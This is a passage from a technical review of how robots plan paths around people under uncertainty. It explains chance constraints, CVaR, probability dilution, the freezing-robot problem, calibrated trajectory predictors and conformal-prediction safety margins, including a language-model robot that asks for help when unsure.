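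More speed did not solve the problem of wide predictions. With several people in the room, they covered most of the free space and the robot became too cautious. Lu and colleagues therefore ruled out fast movement for anyone the camera classed as stationary. This frees a lot of space, but the predictions are confidently wrong when someone who has been standing still sets off.

The safety rule is also looser than Fisac and colleagues'. The planner adds a heavy penalty where the chance of a collision is 10% or more. If the path planner used with five people finds no clear path in time, the robot keeps following its previous one. The system combines the predictions for different people by taking the highest probability at each spot. If two people each have an 8% chance of being at a spot, the map shows 8%, but if they move independently, the chance that at least one is there is about 15%.

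The robot had some near misses, which Lu and colleagues attribute to errors in tracking people and to people behaving differently from the model. They suggest adding a tracking-error bound, which they did not use. It would allow for the robot straying from its path but would not correct a wrong prediction of where a person will walk.

People in the room often changed course because of the robot, which the model doesn't allow for. The robot may then lose confidence in its prediction of someone who is only making way for it, and stay farther away than necessary. In *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021) have the robot infer how strongly it and the person influence each other, and how rational the person appears. The robot uses these estimates to narrow down the human actions it has to guard against. It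 could then pass closer to people who give way, provided it notices in time when someone doesn't.

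## Planners with collision-probability limits, and what calibration changes

The quadcopter in the previous section rejected any path with more than a 1% chance of a collision at some moment. Such a rule, called a chance constraint, allows a plan only if the computed probability of a collision stays below a set limit. Planners usually enforce it through model predictive control, carrying out only the first command of each plan and then replanning from new measurements, as Schwarting and colleagues' controller does.

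As with the quadcopter, the limit applies to a computed probability, so the true risk can far exceed the limit if the predictor's uncertainty estimates are wrong.

### One pedestrian and a 1% limit

Suppose a robot plans to be at a certain spot in two seconds, when the predictor expects a pedestrian to be 3 metres away. To keep the arithmetic simple, the pedestrian moves only along a line through that spot, and contact occurs if they are within 1.5 metres of the robot on either side. If the prediction is a bell curve with standard deviation σ,

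risk = Φ((1.5 − 3)/σ) − Φ((−1.5 − 3)/σ)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard bell curve gives a value below x.

| Standard deviation | Computed risk | Under a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.13% | Allowed |
| 1 m | 6.7% | Rejected |
| 3 m | 24% | Rejected |
| 10 m | 11% | Rejected |
| 150 m | 0.8% | Allowed |

If the predictor reports a standard deviation of 0.5 metres but its errors have a standard deviation of 1 metre, the planner accepts a plan with a 6.7% collision risk. Understating the standard deviation by a factor of two understates the risk by a factor of about 50, because only errors in the tail of the distribution cause a collision here. A test that measures only the distance between predicted and actual positions would not show the problem, because the predicted position is the same in both cases.

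### Limiting the average of the worst outcomes

A chance constraint counts every collision equally. If two plans each have a 1% chance of collision, one at 1 metre per second and the other at 10, both satisfy a 1% limit, although the second is far more dangerous.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) accounts for severity. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024), a survey of such measures, gives a financial example in which the 5% CVaR is the average loss in the worst 5% of scenarios. If loss is measured as impact speed, the first plan's 5% CVaR is 0.2 metres per second, because its worst 5% of outcomes consist of 1% with contact at 1 metre per second and 4% without contact. The second plan's is 2 metres per second. A limit of 0.5 metres per second would allow the first plan and reject the second.

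The difference disappears if the loss is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. For a collision probability *p* of up to 5%, the 5% CVaR is then *p*/0.05, so limiting it to 0.2 is the same as limiting *p* to 1%. *CC-VPSTO* (2024), which presents a planner for robot arms and other robots, shows that for such losses a CVaR limit is always a chance constraint with a stricter threshold.

A planner can also apply CVaR to the clearance between robot and pedestrian, where negative clearance means contact. *DiffCVaR* (2026) uses the fact that if the average clearance in the worst 1% of cases is not negative, the chance of contact is at most 1%. The reverse does not hold. In the pedestrian example with a standard deviation of 0.6 metres, the risk of contact is 0.6%, so the plan passes the chance constraint. But the average clearance in the worst 1% of cases is about −0.1 metres, so the plan fails the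 CVaR constraint.

Neither measure corrects a false prediction. With a stated standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the average worst-case clearance is about +0.17 metres, and the plan passes even if the true standard deviation is 1 metre. *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control* (2026) tested a similar failure in simulation by biasing the prediction of an obstacle moving towards a vehicle. A planner that estimated risk by sampling from this predictor collided even when set to be highly risk-averse. It violated the obstacle constraint at a rate of 52.9%, compared with 6.0% for a planner whose margins assumed no particular distribution shape.

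### Probability dilution

In the last row of the pedestrian table, the plan passes even though the predictor gives almost no information about where the person is. This effect is called probability dilution. As the uncertainty grows from a small value, more of the bell curve reaches the contact zone and the risk rises, up to about 24% in the example. Beyond that, the curve spreads so widely that less and less of it lies in the 3 metres where contact would occur, so the risk falls.

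A standard deviation of 150 metres is absurd for a prediction of a pedestrian's position two seconds ahead, and along a line the risk doesn't fall below 1% until the standard deviation reaches about 120 metres. In two dimensions, the probability spreads over an area, so the risk falls at much smaller standard deviations. If contact occurs within a circle of 1.5 metres, the risk is back below 5% at a standard deviation of about 4 metres in each direction, and below 1% at about 10 metres. Uncertainty about the robot's own position has the same effect as uncertainty about the pedestrian's, because contact depends on the distance between them.

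Dilution is a practical problem for satellites, whose positions are often uncertain by hundreds of metres although they are only metres across. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) shows that if the uncertainty is ten times the combined radius of two objects, the computed probability of a collision cannot exceed about 0.5%, even when they are heading straight for each other. A group at NASA treats anything above 0.044% as high risk. For two objects with a combined radius of 5 metres, no collision course could reach that threshold until the uncertainty fell below about 170 metres. Lowering the threshold is not a general remedy, because the right threshold depends on the quality of the data, which differs between encounters.

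The calculation is correct. If a satellite's engine had pushed it in a random direction, a wider spread of possible paths would make a collision less likely. Balch and colleagues object to treating poor tracking data the same way, because measuring a satellite badly does not move it off a collision course. In the terms used for cars, the first spread is aleatoric and the second is epistemic.

They also prove a broader result, the false confidence theorem. If a method represents uncertainty about a fixed quantity with an ordinary continuous probability distribution, there is some false statement about that quantity that will almost always receive a high probability. The proof takes a range around the true value so narrow that hardly any probability falls inside it. The statement that the value lies outside this range is then false but gets a high probability. This matters if someone would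 act on the false statement, as a satellite operator would on "the two objects will miss each other."

If the distribution is calibrated, 0.8% is a fair estimate of how often encounters with such poor data end in a collision. Driving on is still not necessarily the best choice, because a robot that can't locate a pedestrian can usually slow down and look again with little downside. A limit on collision probability doesn't require this, since the plan already satisfies the limit.

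Balch and colleagues instead recommend drawing a region around each object that grows with the uncertainty, and manoeuvring if the regions overlap. In the pedestrian example, the contact zone starts 1.5 metres from the predicted position. A region that should contain the person 99% of the time reaches about 1.3 metres from that position when the standard deviation is 0.5 metres, so the plan passes. When the standard deviation is 1 metre, the region reaches 2.6 metres and the plan fails. It also fails with a standard deviation of 150 metres, where the region reaches almost 390 metres.

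### The freezing robot

A region that keeps growing avoids dilution but can leave the robot nowhere to go. Suppose a pedestrian's predicted speed has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres per second, so their position has a standard deviation of 3 metres after six seconds. Under a 1% chance constraint, the robot must then stay about 8.4 metres from the predicted position, so one person blocks almost 17 metres of the line in the example.

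Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, calls the result the freezing robot problem. Once a crowd is complex enough, the planner rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours, although a usable path typically exists. Detours can also be dangerous. In one of his examples, the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

Wide predictions can lead to two opposite mistakes, dilution and freezing. In dilution, the computed risk is too small to stop the robot, while in freezing it is above the limit everywhere the robot could go. The same planner can make either mistake, depending on how wide the predictions are and how strict the limit is.

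Better predictions do not always prevent freezing. If several people walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, a planner that knows each path exactly still finds no gap, although the people would make room if the robot came closer. Trautman therefore predicted the movements of the people and the robot together, allowing each to give way to the other. His tests in a busy Caltech dining hall totalled 488 runs. A planner that predicted each person separately behaved unsafely more than three times as often as his best cooperative version. At densities near one person per square metre, the cooperative version did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control.

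This is unusually direct evidence, because the robot moved among people who could respond to it. It also limits what we can expect calibration to achieve. A predictor's uncertainty about each person could be perfectly calibrated and still not account for people stepping aside.

### Calibrated predictions in recorded crowds

Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026), in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, tested whether better-calibrated predictions help a planner. They used four neural networks that predict each pedestrian's position as a two-dimensional bell curve. For each network, they compared a version trained with the usual objective, which can make a predictor overconfident, with one trained with a new objective.

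The new objective builds on the calibration test from the first section, which measures how many standard deviations separate the true and predicted positions. During training, the objective compares the whole distribution of these distances with the distribution that correct bell curves would produce, and penalises the difference. A second term penalises the distance between the predicted and true positions, since a prediction can be well calibrated but very vague.

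The researchers placed a simulated robot in recordings of pedestrians at four locations (ETH, HOTEL, ZARA and UNIV). The predictor observed each person for 3.2 seconds and predicted the next 4.8 seconds. The robot succeeded if it reached its goal without hitting anyone or getting stuck. Testing four networks at each location gave 16 comparisons.

The most striking case is a network called DSTIGCN at ETH.

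| | Usual training | Calibrated training |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction error | 1.14 m | 3.25 m |
| True positions within two standard deviations (86% expected) | 50% | 79% |
| Trips completed | 80% | 91% |
| Trips with a collision | 20% | 9% |
| Average path length | 15.8 m | 20.6 m |

With the calibrated predictor, the robot completed more trips, even though the average prediction error was almost three times as large. The usual version was badly overconfident, so the planner left too little room around people. The calibrated version's uncertainty estimates were closer to its actual errors, but the robot took paths about 30% longer and needed slightly more than twice the travel time.

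Success rose in 10 of the 16 comparisons, fell in 5 and stayed the same in 1. Changes in average prediction error predicted these outcomes poorly.

| Average error after calibrated training | Success rose | Success unchanged | Success fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Same | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Higher | 6 | 1 | 2 |

Among networks tested at the same location, the more accurate ones did not always have higher success rates. With the usual training, the least accurate network at ETH had the highest success rate, 95%, and the most accurate had 80%. At HOTEL, the least accurate network was also the least successful. So average error can be useful, but choosing a predictor by it alone could give the planner a worse one.

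The change in calibration was a better guide to changes in success. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues measure the average gap between the stated and actual share of true positions over 100 confidence levels. In the nine comparisons where this gap shrank by more than 0.04, success rose eight times and never fell. In the other seven, success rose twice and fell five times. However, the 0.04 cut-off was chosen after the fact to fit these results, and each fall, like some of the rises, amounts to only one to three trips.

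#### What the extra success costs

Across the 16 comparisons, the average success rate rose from 83% to 86%. Total travel time increased by about 11% and total path length by about 4%, so the robot took longer routes and also moved more slowly or waited more. Results varied widely. For one network at ZARA, success rose from 80% to 85%, but travel time increased by 37% and the robot got stuck on 4% of trips, up from 2%. For another network at UNIV, success rose from 71% to 85% with almost no extra time.

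Whether the longer trips are worthwhile depends on how bad a collision is compared with a delay. On the scale from the cyclist example, a collision is a loss of 1,000, so cutting its probability from 20% to 9% reduces the expected loss by 110 per trip. That is far more than a small robot is likely to lose by taking longer. A delivery company might give delays more weight, but it would also be reluctant to run a robot that hits someone on 9% of its trips.

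The experiment doesn't fully separate calibration from caution. An overconfident predictor becomes better calibrated when its stated uncertainty grows, which also makes the planner keep farther away. A planner with an arbitrary extra margin might have done just as well. The researchers trained one network with an objective that made it underconfident, but they report no planning results for it. Those results would have been a useful comparison.

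The planner's collision limit may also have had only a small effect. Its formula resembles the one Schwarting and colleagues used, and the required margin first grows with uncertainty and then shrinks. When a prediction has the same spread in every direction, the published settings require at most 0.54 metres between the robot and the predicted position, and no distance once the standard deviation exceeds 0.63 metres. A separate rule always requires 0.8 metres, so the collision limit has no effect in these cases, though it can matter when the spread is uneven. Otherwise, uncertainty influences the robot through a penalty for being close to a person, with distance measured in standard deviations.

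#### People who cannot step aside

As in the quadcopter tests, the pedestrians were replayed from recordings and could not react to the robot, so some of the collisions would probably not have happened with real people. The tests could also have missed collisions, since someone who steps aside for the robot may move somewhere they never went in the recording. Trautman's results suggest that this kind of interaction matters most in dense crowds.

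The trips also provide less evidence than the same number of independent trips would. The 44 trips at ETH use 11 stretches of video, with four routes through each. Each stretch lasts 16 seconds and starts 8 seconds after the previous one, so neighbouring stretches share half their footage.

Finally, every planning test used a predictor trained at the location where it was tested. When Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues trained DSTIGCN on three locations and tested its predictions on the fourth, the new version's average calibration gap was 0.152, compared with 0.056 when it was trained and tested at the same location. The new version still did better than the usual one on average, but a robot in a new location would have lost much of the benefit.

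### Checking the predicted risk against collisions

A calibrated predictor does not guarantee that the planner's collision probability is right, because the planner also has to combine predictions for several people with the robot's position and shape. In *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026) checked that probability by comparing, at each moment, the risk their planner had computed for the next step with whether a collision occurred.

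The planner generates 400 variations of its current plan 20 times a second, estimates the risk of each at every step of the next two seconds, and averages the variations, giving more weight to better ones. A simulated wheeled robot had to travel 36 metres along a corridor with people walking along and across it. The corridor had no landmarks, so the robot's estimate of its own position was also uncertain. In the most crowded scene, the new planner completed 78% of trips, compared with 50% for an earlier planner that ignored uncertainty about the robot's position and 48% for one without a collision-probability estimate.

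The researchers then deliberately overstated or understated the two sources of uncertainty. The table gives the results for the most crowded scene, with at least 100 runs per row. A "collision" means that the centres of the robot and a person were less than 0.8 metres apart. The observed rate is the share of time steps with a collision, counting only successful trips.

| Uncertainty about people | Uncertainty about the robot's position | Trips completed | Time | Predicted risk | Observed rate |
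|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Default | 78% | 48 s | Not given | 4.2% |
| Understated | Understated | 88% | 47 s | 0.09% | 4.8% |
| Understated | Overstated | 47% | 47 s | 0.04% | 5.3% |
| Overstated | Understated | 95% | 57 s | 1.59% | 4.1% |
| Overstated | Overstated | 67% | 47 s | 0.76% | 4.8% |

Serfling and colleagues interpret the last two rows as freezing followed by dilution. When the planner overstated only the uncertainty about people, the robot slowed down and took about ten seconds longer, but it still completed 95% of trips, so "freezing" is a strong word for the effect. When the planner overstated both uncertainties, the predicted risk halved, the robot sped up and the success rate fell to 67%.

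Dilution fits these numbers but may not fully explain them. Overstating the uncertainty about the robot's position also cut success from 88% to 47% when the uncertainty about people was understated. The researchers overstated the position uncertainty by changing settings in the program that estimates the robot's position, so the estimates may also have become worse. A test that changed only the stated uncertainty would settle this.

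The results also don't show that the best-calibrated inputs give the most successful planner. The untuned default settings did worse than two deliberately distorted combinations. The difference from the 88% row could be chance, but the difference from the 95% row is too large. Serfling and colleagues conclude that safety requires calibrated uncertainty, and their results show that simply inflating it is unreliable. However, no setting they tested was shown to be well calibrated for both sources, so the success rate of such a setting is unknown.

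#### A risk estimate that is always too low

The predicted risk was lower than the observed collision rate in all 12 combinations of settings and crowd density, by a factor of about 2.5 at best and more than 100 at worst. The planner's risk estimate was still too low even when uncertainty was overstated.

One cause may be that the planner uses a smaller collision area than the test does. According to the published formulas, the planner counts a collision when a person's position falls inside a square 0.8 metres wide centred on the robot, an area of 0.64 square metres. The test counts a collision when the person is within 0.8 metres of the robot, a circle with an area of about 2 square metres. If a person is about equally likely to be anywhere in that circle, the planner's estimate is too low by a factor of about three. This could explain the whole gap in the 95% row, but not the much larger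 gaps where the planner understated the uncertainty about people.

The collision limit is also unclear. The definition allows a risk of at most 5% at each step, but the printed rule rejects a plan only if its risk exceeds 95%. If the software follows the printed rule, it rejects almost no plans, and collision risk affects the robot's choice only as a penalty when the planner compares plans.

The researchers scored the predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a collision, 0 for none). Lower is better. When the planner understated both uncertainties, it scored 0.0472 in the most crowded scene. A constant forecast of zero risk would have scored 0.0482, so the planner's estimates provided almost no useful information. When the planner overstated uncertainty about people and understated uncertainty about its own position,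 it scored 0.0348, compared with 0.0406 for a constant forecast of zero.

Unlike a success rate alone, these checks can reveal that a planner succeeds for reasons unrelated to its risk estimate. They require simulation, because nobody could let a robot collide with people hundreds of times to measure the collision rate. But the simulated people all follow one mathematical model of walking, and the researchers chose the errors in stated uncertainty, so the sizes of the gaps are specific to this corridor. The finding that more stated uncertainty can make a robot bolder is more likely to hold elsewhere, because it also follows from the geometry.

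### Passing doubt about an object's type to the planner

The third experiment of 2026 concerns cars and starts with how objects are classified, before their motion is predicted. Shah and colleagues tested a predictor, HAICU, that receives a probability for each possible label, whereas Uber's software in Tempe passed on one label at a time. They compared HAICU with Trajectron++, the otherwise nearly identical network from the previous section, and with a simple rule that every vehicle keeps its present speed and direction. All three supplied predictions to the same planner, which keeps the car out of a region that should contain the other vehicle with a chosen probability. This region always grows with the stated uncertainty, so the planner avoids dilution but may become too cautious.

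HAICU predicted better than Trajectron++ on data that included label probabilities. Over eight seconds, the closest of five sampled paths had an average error of 5.00 metres for HAICU and 5.62 metres for Trajectron++. The driving tests used nuPlan, a simulator that starts from recorded traffic and lets the other vehicles react to the car. nuPlan's scenes contain no label probabilities, so the driving scores don't measure the effect of passing them on.

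| Predictor | Average error over 8 s in nuPlan | Driving score, 3 s horizon | Driving score, 8 s horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAICU | 5.70 m | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Trajectron++ | 4.71 m | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Constant speed and direction | 3.87 m | 0.70 | 0.72 |

At eight seconds, the predictor with the largest error had the best driving score. Its lead over Trajectron++ is well outside the margin of error, but its lead over the constant-speed rule could be due to chance. As with the pedestrian recordings, average error alone was a poor way to choose a predictor.

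Shah and colleagues attribute HAICU's success to better-calibrated predictions, but their calibration measure was 0.13 for both networks and 0.14 for the simple rule. HAICU did give the actual paths a higher probability, and its predictions were narrower. Based on the published averages, its predicted regions were typically about a sixth the size of Trajectron++'s, which would leave the planner more room to drive.

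Width is not the full explanation either. When the researchers shrank Trajectron++'s regions to a quarter of their area, its score rose only from 0.56 to 0.58. In one scene, Trajectron++ failed to predict that a car behind would turn right, and resizing a region that is in the wrong place doesn't help.

The results for the constant-speed rule show the risk of relying on any single measure. Its standard deviation is 14 centimetres no matter how far ahead it predicts, although its average error over eight seconds is almost 4 metres. It gave what actually happened a far lower probability than the other two did, yet the planner drove better with it than with Trajectron++. Shah and colleagues suggest that vehicles in many nuPlan scenes keep a nearly constant speed. The planner also makes a new prediction at every step, so it often corrects an error eight seconds ahead before the car gets there.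 The rule's overconfidence would matter when another car suddenly turns, but such scenes may be too rare in the test to affect the average score much.

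## Safety margins and requests for help from conformal prediction

The planners in the previous section relied on the predictor's uncertainty estimates. Conformal prediction instead sets a margin from the predictor's past errors. It works with any predictor and doesn't assume that the errors follow a bell curve or any other shape.

### From past errors to a margin

Suppose an engineer runs a pedestrian predictor on 99 recorded walks and measures the error of its one-second-ahead prediction in each. The 90th smallest error is 0.6 metres. If the next walk is like the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 errors, so there is a 90% chance that it is no larger than 0.6 metres. A circle with a radius of 0.6 metres around the next prediction therefore has a 90% chance of containing the pedestrian.

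For *K* past errors and an accepted failure rate δ, the margin is the *p*th smallest error, where

p = (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

The argument requires only that every ordering of the old and new errors be equally likely, a condition called exchangeability. A bad predictor produces a wide margin, but the guarantee still holds.

A plan has many steps, and the margins should hold at all of them. The simplest way to cover ten steps jointly is to divide the 10% failure rate evenly, so each step may fail 1% of the time. The chance that at least one step fails is then at most the sum of these rates, 10%. But with 99 recorded walks, *p* is now 99, so each margin is the largest error recorded for that step. With eleven steps, *p* would be 100, and the formula gives an infinite margin because there is no 100th error. Covering *T* steps this way takes at least T/δ − 1 recordings.

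The even split also makes the margins wider than necessary, because errors tend to occur together. When someone turns unexpectedly, the predictions for all the later steps fail at once. An alternative is to take the largest error in each walk and use the 90th smallest of those 99 numbers as a single margin for every step. This works well if all the predictions are made equally far ahead. Otherwise, the errors in the most distant predictions determine the margin, which is then too wide for the near steps.

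### A planner that keeps outside the margins

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, put these margins into a planner that replans at every step. The robot must plan to stay at least the safety distance plus the margin from each predicted position. With a safety distance of 0.5 metres and a margin of 0.6, it plans to stay at least 1.1 metres from where it predicts a person will be. If the person is up to 0.6 metres from that position, the robot is still at least 0.5 metres from them.

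They prove that the robot keeps its safety distance at every step of a run with a probability of at least 1 − δ, under three conditions:

1. The recorded trajectories are independent samples from the same distribution as the new one.
2. The robot's motion doesn't change how people move.
3. The planner finds a plan at every step.

The third condition is easy to overlook. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) applies similar margins to a robot's errors in predicting its own motion, but counts coverage only over the plans its planner returns. Adding the margins can make a solvable problem unsolvable, and the guarantee does not cover what the robot does then.

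In the first experiment, a simulated robot moved among three pedestrians for 20 steps, or 2.5 seconds. With an accepted failure rate of 5% and 2,000 recordings, each margin was the 1,996th smallest error. The pedestrians stayed within all the margins calculated at the start in 498 of 500 test cases (99.6%), above the required 95%. The difference suggests how much caution is added by splitting the failure rate evenly across the steps. Replanning recovered some of the lost efficiency, because predictions of the near future have smaller margins. The average penalty, which increases with speed, was 367 with replanning and 414 without it.

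The second experiment used CARLA, a driving simulator, in which a car crossed an intersection with four pedestrians. The car broke its safety constraint in 1 of 100 runs, and the target allowed 5. However, the planner in this test differed from the one in the proof:

- Each run had 60 planning steps, but Lindemann and colleagues divided the 5% by only 30 because they had too few recordings. Over a whole run, the sum therefore guarantees 90%, not 95%.
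- For each distance into the future, they used the smallest of the margins calculated at different times in the run.
- They let the planner cut into a margin so that it would always find a plan.

The result is still encouraging, but it doesn't directly confirm the theorem. The pedestrians also followed paths from a test set collected in advance, so the second condition held automatically.

Even the first condition is hard to check. *KEPT* (2026) reuses a step of the proof in a method for navigating enclosed spaces. It treats the method's coverage on held-out recordings as evidence rather than proof, because neighbouring measurements in one recording are correlated.

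### Margins that change during the run

A fixed margin can't respond when people begin to move differently. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2022), Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues therefore resize it as new errors arrive. Their system adjusts its working failure rate δₜ after each step:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

Here δ is the target, eₜ is 1 if the last error exceeded the margin and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. Suppose the target is 10%, γ is 0.05 and the system keeps the last 30 errors.

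| | Working failure rate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 28th smallest of 30 errors |
| After one miss | 5.5% | The largest error |
| After a second miss | 1% | Infinite by the formula |

In practice, the designers cap the margin at the largest physically possible error, since an obstacle can accelerate only so much in one step. Each successful prediction raises the working rate by 0.5 percentage points and each miss lowers it by 4.5, so nine successes cancel one miss, and about 10% of predictions miss over time.

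This guarantee doesn't require new cases to resemble old ones, and it holds even if the robot influences the people around it. It still requires a plan at every step, and it is weaker because it covers only the average over a run. The probability of keeping the safety distance, averaged over the run's *T* steps, is at least 1 − δ − (δ₀ + γ)/(Tγ), where δ₀ is the starting rate. In the example, the last term is 3/T, which is 3 percentage points after 100 steps and keeps shrinking as the run continues.

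With a 5% failure rate, Lindemann and colleagues' guarantee means that at least 95% of runs have no violations. At the same rate, the adaptive guarantee allows about 30 violations in every run of 600 steps, and all of them could come in the few seconds when someone steps in front of the robot.

Dixit and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone dodging a frisbee, with 1,000 throws per setting. At a 5% failure rate, the drone avoided the frisbee every time its planner found a plan, and on average it passed about a third closer to the frisbee than with a standard method that assumes bell-curve errors. But the planner found a plan only 81% of the time, compared with 98% for the standard method. When γ was too large, sudden jumps in the margin caused these planning failures, and the researchers suggest adding a backup controller.

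*When World Models Lie* (2026) includes such a fallback. Its margin starts at the maximum, when the system has little data, and large prediction errors make the system switch to the fallback earlier. Its theorem limits only the share of time steps in which the error exceeds the margin, so here too those steps can occur close together.

### A robot that asks which bowl

Conformal prediction can also narrow a list of actions. In *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), Ren, Dixit and colleagues presented KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a large language model. In one example, a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter.

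The language model writes four possible actions, and the program adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model then gives each option a probability, which is used as its score. To calibrate the system, people label the right option in 400 example scenarios. The error for each scenario is 1 minus the score of the right option, and a high quantile of these errors sets a minimum score. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option that reaches the minimum. It acts if exactly one option is left and otherwise asks a person.

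For example, the minimum might be 0.2. If the plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both remain and the robot asks which one to use. If the plastic bowl scores 0.85, the robot uses it without asking.

The model's probabilities don't have to be calibrated. If the model often gives the right option a low score, the minimum score falls, so more options remain and the robot asks for help more often. For instance, with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last two options on the list, KnowNo still chose the right plan in 87% of cases, above the target of 85%, but it asked for help in 86%. With PaLM-2L, the model used in the main experiments, it asked in 67%.

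For tasks with several steps, KnowNo uses the lowest score that any correct action in the sequence received, much like taking the largest error in each walk. This avoids dividing the allowed failure rate among the steps.

The table gives the results for two real robots, one sorting toy food by a person's preferences over 50 trials and the other working in an office kitchen. "Simple Set" adds options, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches a chosen level. Ren and colleagues set that level so that the two methods would choose the right plan equally often, which makes the help rates comparable.

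| Task and target | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0 |
| Kitchen, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0 |

Simple Set chose the right plan as often as KnowNo, so most of the improvement over the robot that never asks comes from asking at all. KnowNo's request rate was 14 percentage points lower than Simple Set's, but it still asked at least once in 92% of the sorting trials. The researchers had deliberately made the instructions ambiguous, so a robot with clearer instructions should ask less.

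In the kitchen, the robot chose the right plan in 87% of tasks but completed only 76%. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out the chosen action and that the text given to the language model describes the scene correctly.

KnowNo can also fail in two ways. If several options remain but the right one is missing, the robot asks for help and the person can stop it. If a single wrong option remains, the robot makes a confident error by acting on it without asking. The guarantee limits the combined rate of these failures, but not what share of them are confident errors. It also treats putting a metal bowl in the microwave the same as putting a toy egg in the wrong place.

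### Average coverage and hard scenes

Because coverage is an average over situations, a 90% guarantee allows a split like this one.

| Scenes | Share of all scenes | Coverage | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 98% | 78.4% |
| Hard | 20% | 58% | 11.6% |
| All | 100% | | 90% |

The guarantee holds here, although the margin fails in 42% of the hard scenes. Ideally, coverage would be 90% in each situation, but according to *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026), this is impossible with finite data unless the region includes every possible outcome.

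That paper compromises by dividing situations into groups and calibrating a margin for each. *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles* (2026) does this with groups such as types of manoeuvre or road segment, and *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) separates lane changes, intersections, roundabouts and normal driving.

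Separate margins need more data. Of 99 recorded errors, about 20 would come from hard scenes, which is enough for 90% coverage at a single step. Covering ten steps jointly with the even split would take 99 errors from hard scenes alone, or about 500 recordings in total. For a type of scene that makes up one in 1,000, it would take about 99,000 recordings. *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026) does not fix the groups in advance, but its guarantee is also weaker for rare groups. Its bound on the gap between target and actual coverage is ten times looser for a group that is a tenth as common.

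The robot must also be able to tell which group it is in. If Uber's software had used a separate margin for each type of object, it would have given Herzberg a vehicle's margin at one moment and a bicycle's the next.

Good coverage in every group doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions either. *Particle-Based Conformal Prediction for Contact-Aware Uncertainty Calibration in Stratified Configuration Spaces* (2026) reports adequate coverage for each type of contact between a robot and an object, but cautions that this may not improve the robot's performance. Correct margins can also be too wide to use. In *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), a predictor that assumes constant speed and direction needed a margin of about 1 metre for predictions half a second ahead and about 27 metres for six seconds ahead. A circle that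 size can cover a whole intersection, so a planner that had to stay outside it would be unable to proceed.

The basic guarantee is also an average over possible sets of recordings, while a robot normally uses only one set. With a 90% target, about 6% of sets of 99 errors give a margin that covers less than 85% of new cases. Ren and colleagues allow for this by calibrating KnowNo for a higher target, about 89% if they want to be 99% sure of at least 85% coverage with 400 examples. On recorded traffic, *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* found that the standard method met its average target but not the stricter guarantee that a single set will very probably give enough coverage. Methods designed for the stricter guarantee met both.

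### When the robot's caution changes how others move

Adding a margin changes the robot's path, and the people around it may respond by moving differently from the people in the recordings, so the margin may no longer fit their behavior. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, simulated this with two or three vehicles that predicted and avoided one another. They recorded encounters without margins, calibrated the margins once, and then ran the vehicles with the margins in place. A "miss" in the table is a position outside the predicted region.

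| | Target for misses | Observed misses | Runs with a collision | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, calibrated once | 15% | 0.3% | 0% | 90.5% |
| Two vehicles, repeated calibration | 15% | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97% |
| Three vehicles, calibrated once | 10% | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Three vehicles, repeated calibration | 10% | 7.1% | 0% | 97% |

With two vehicles, only one of which used margins, the procedure made the margins far too wide, and that vehicle was so cautious that some runs ended in deadlock. With three vehicles, all using margins, the same procedure made them far too narrow, and misses rose to four times the target. Few of those misses led to a collision, because a vehicle can leave its predicted region by moving away.

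To fix this, Binny and Dixit run the vehicles with the new margins, record what happens, recalibrate, and repeat until the margins stop changing. In the rows marked "repeated calibration", they also retrained the predictor each time. Without retraining, the three-vehicle version missed 11% of positions, slightly above the target, and its margins began to change again when they continued the process. The guarantee applies only once the margins have settled.

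Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, try to protect those rounds too. Before each change of plan, they add an allowance for how much the change could alter other people's motion. If *r* is the current margin and the latest recordings call for a smaller one, *q*, the next margin is

(q + κr) / (1 + κ)

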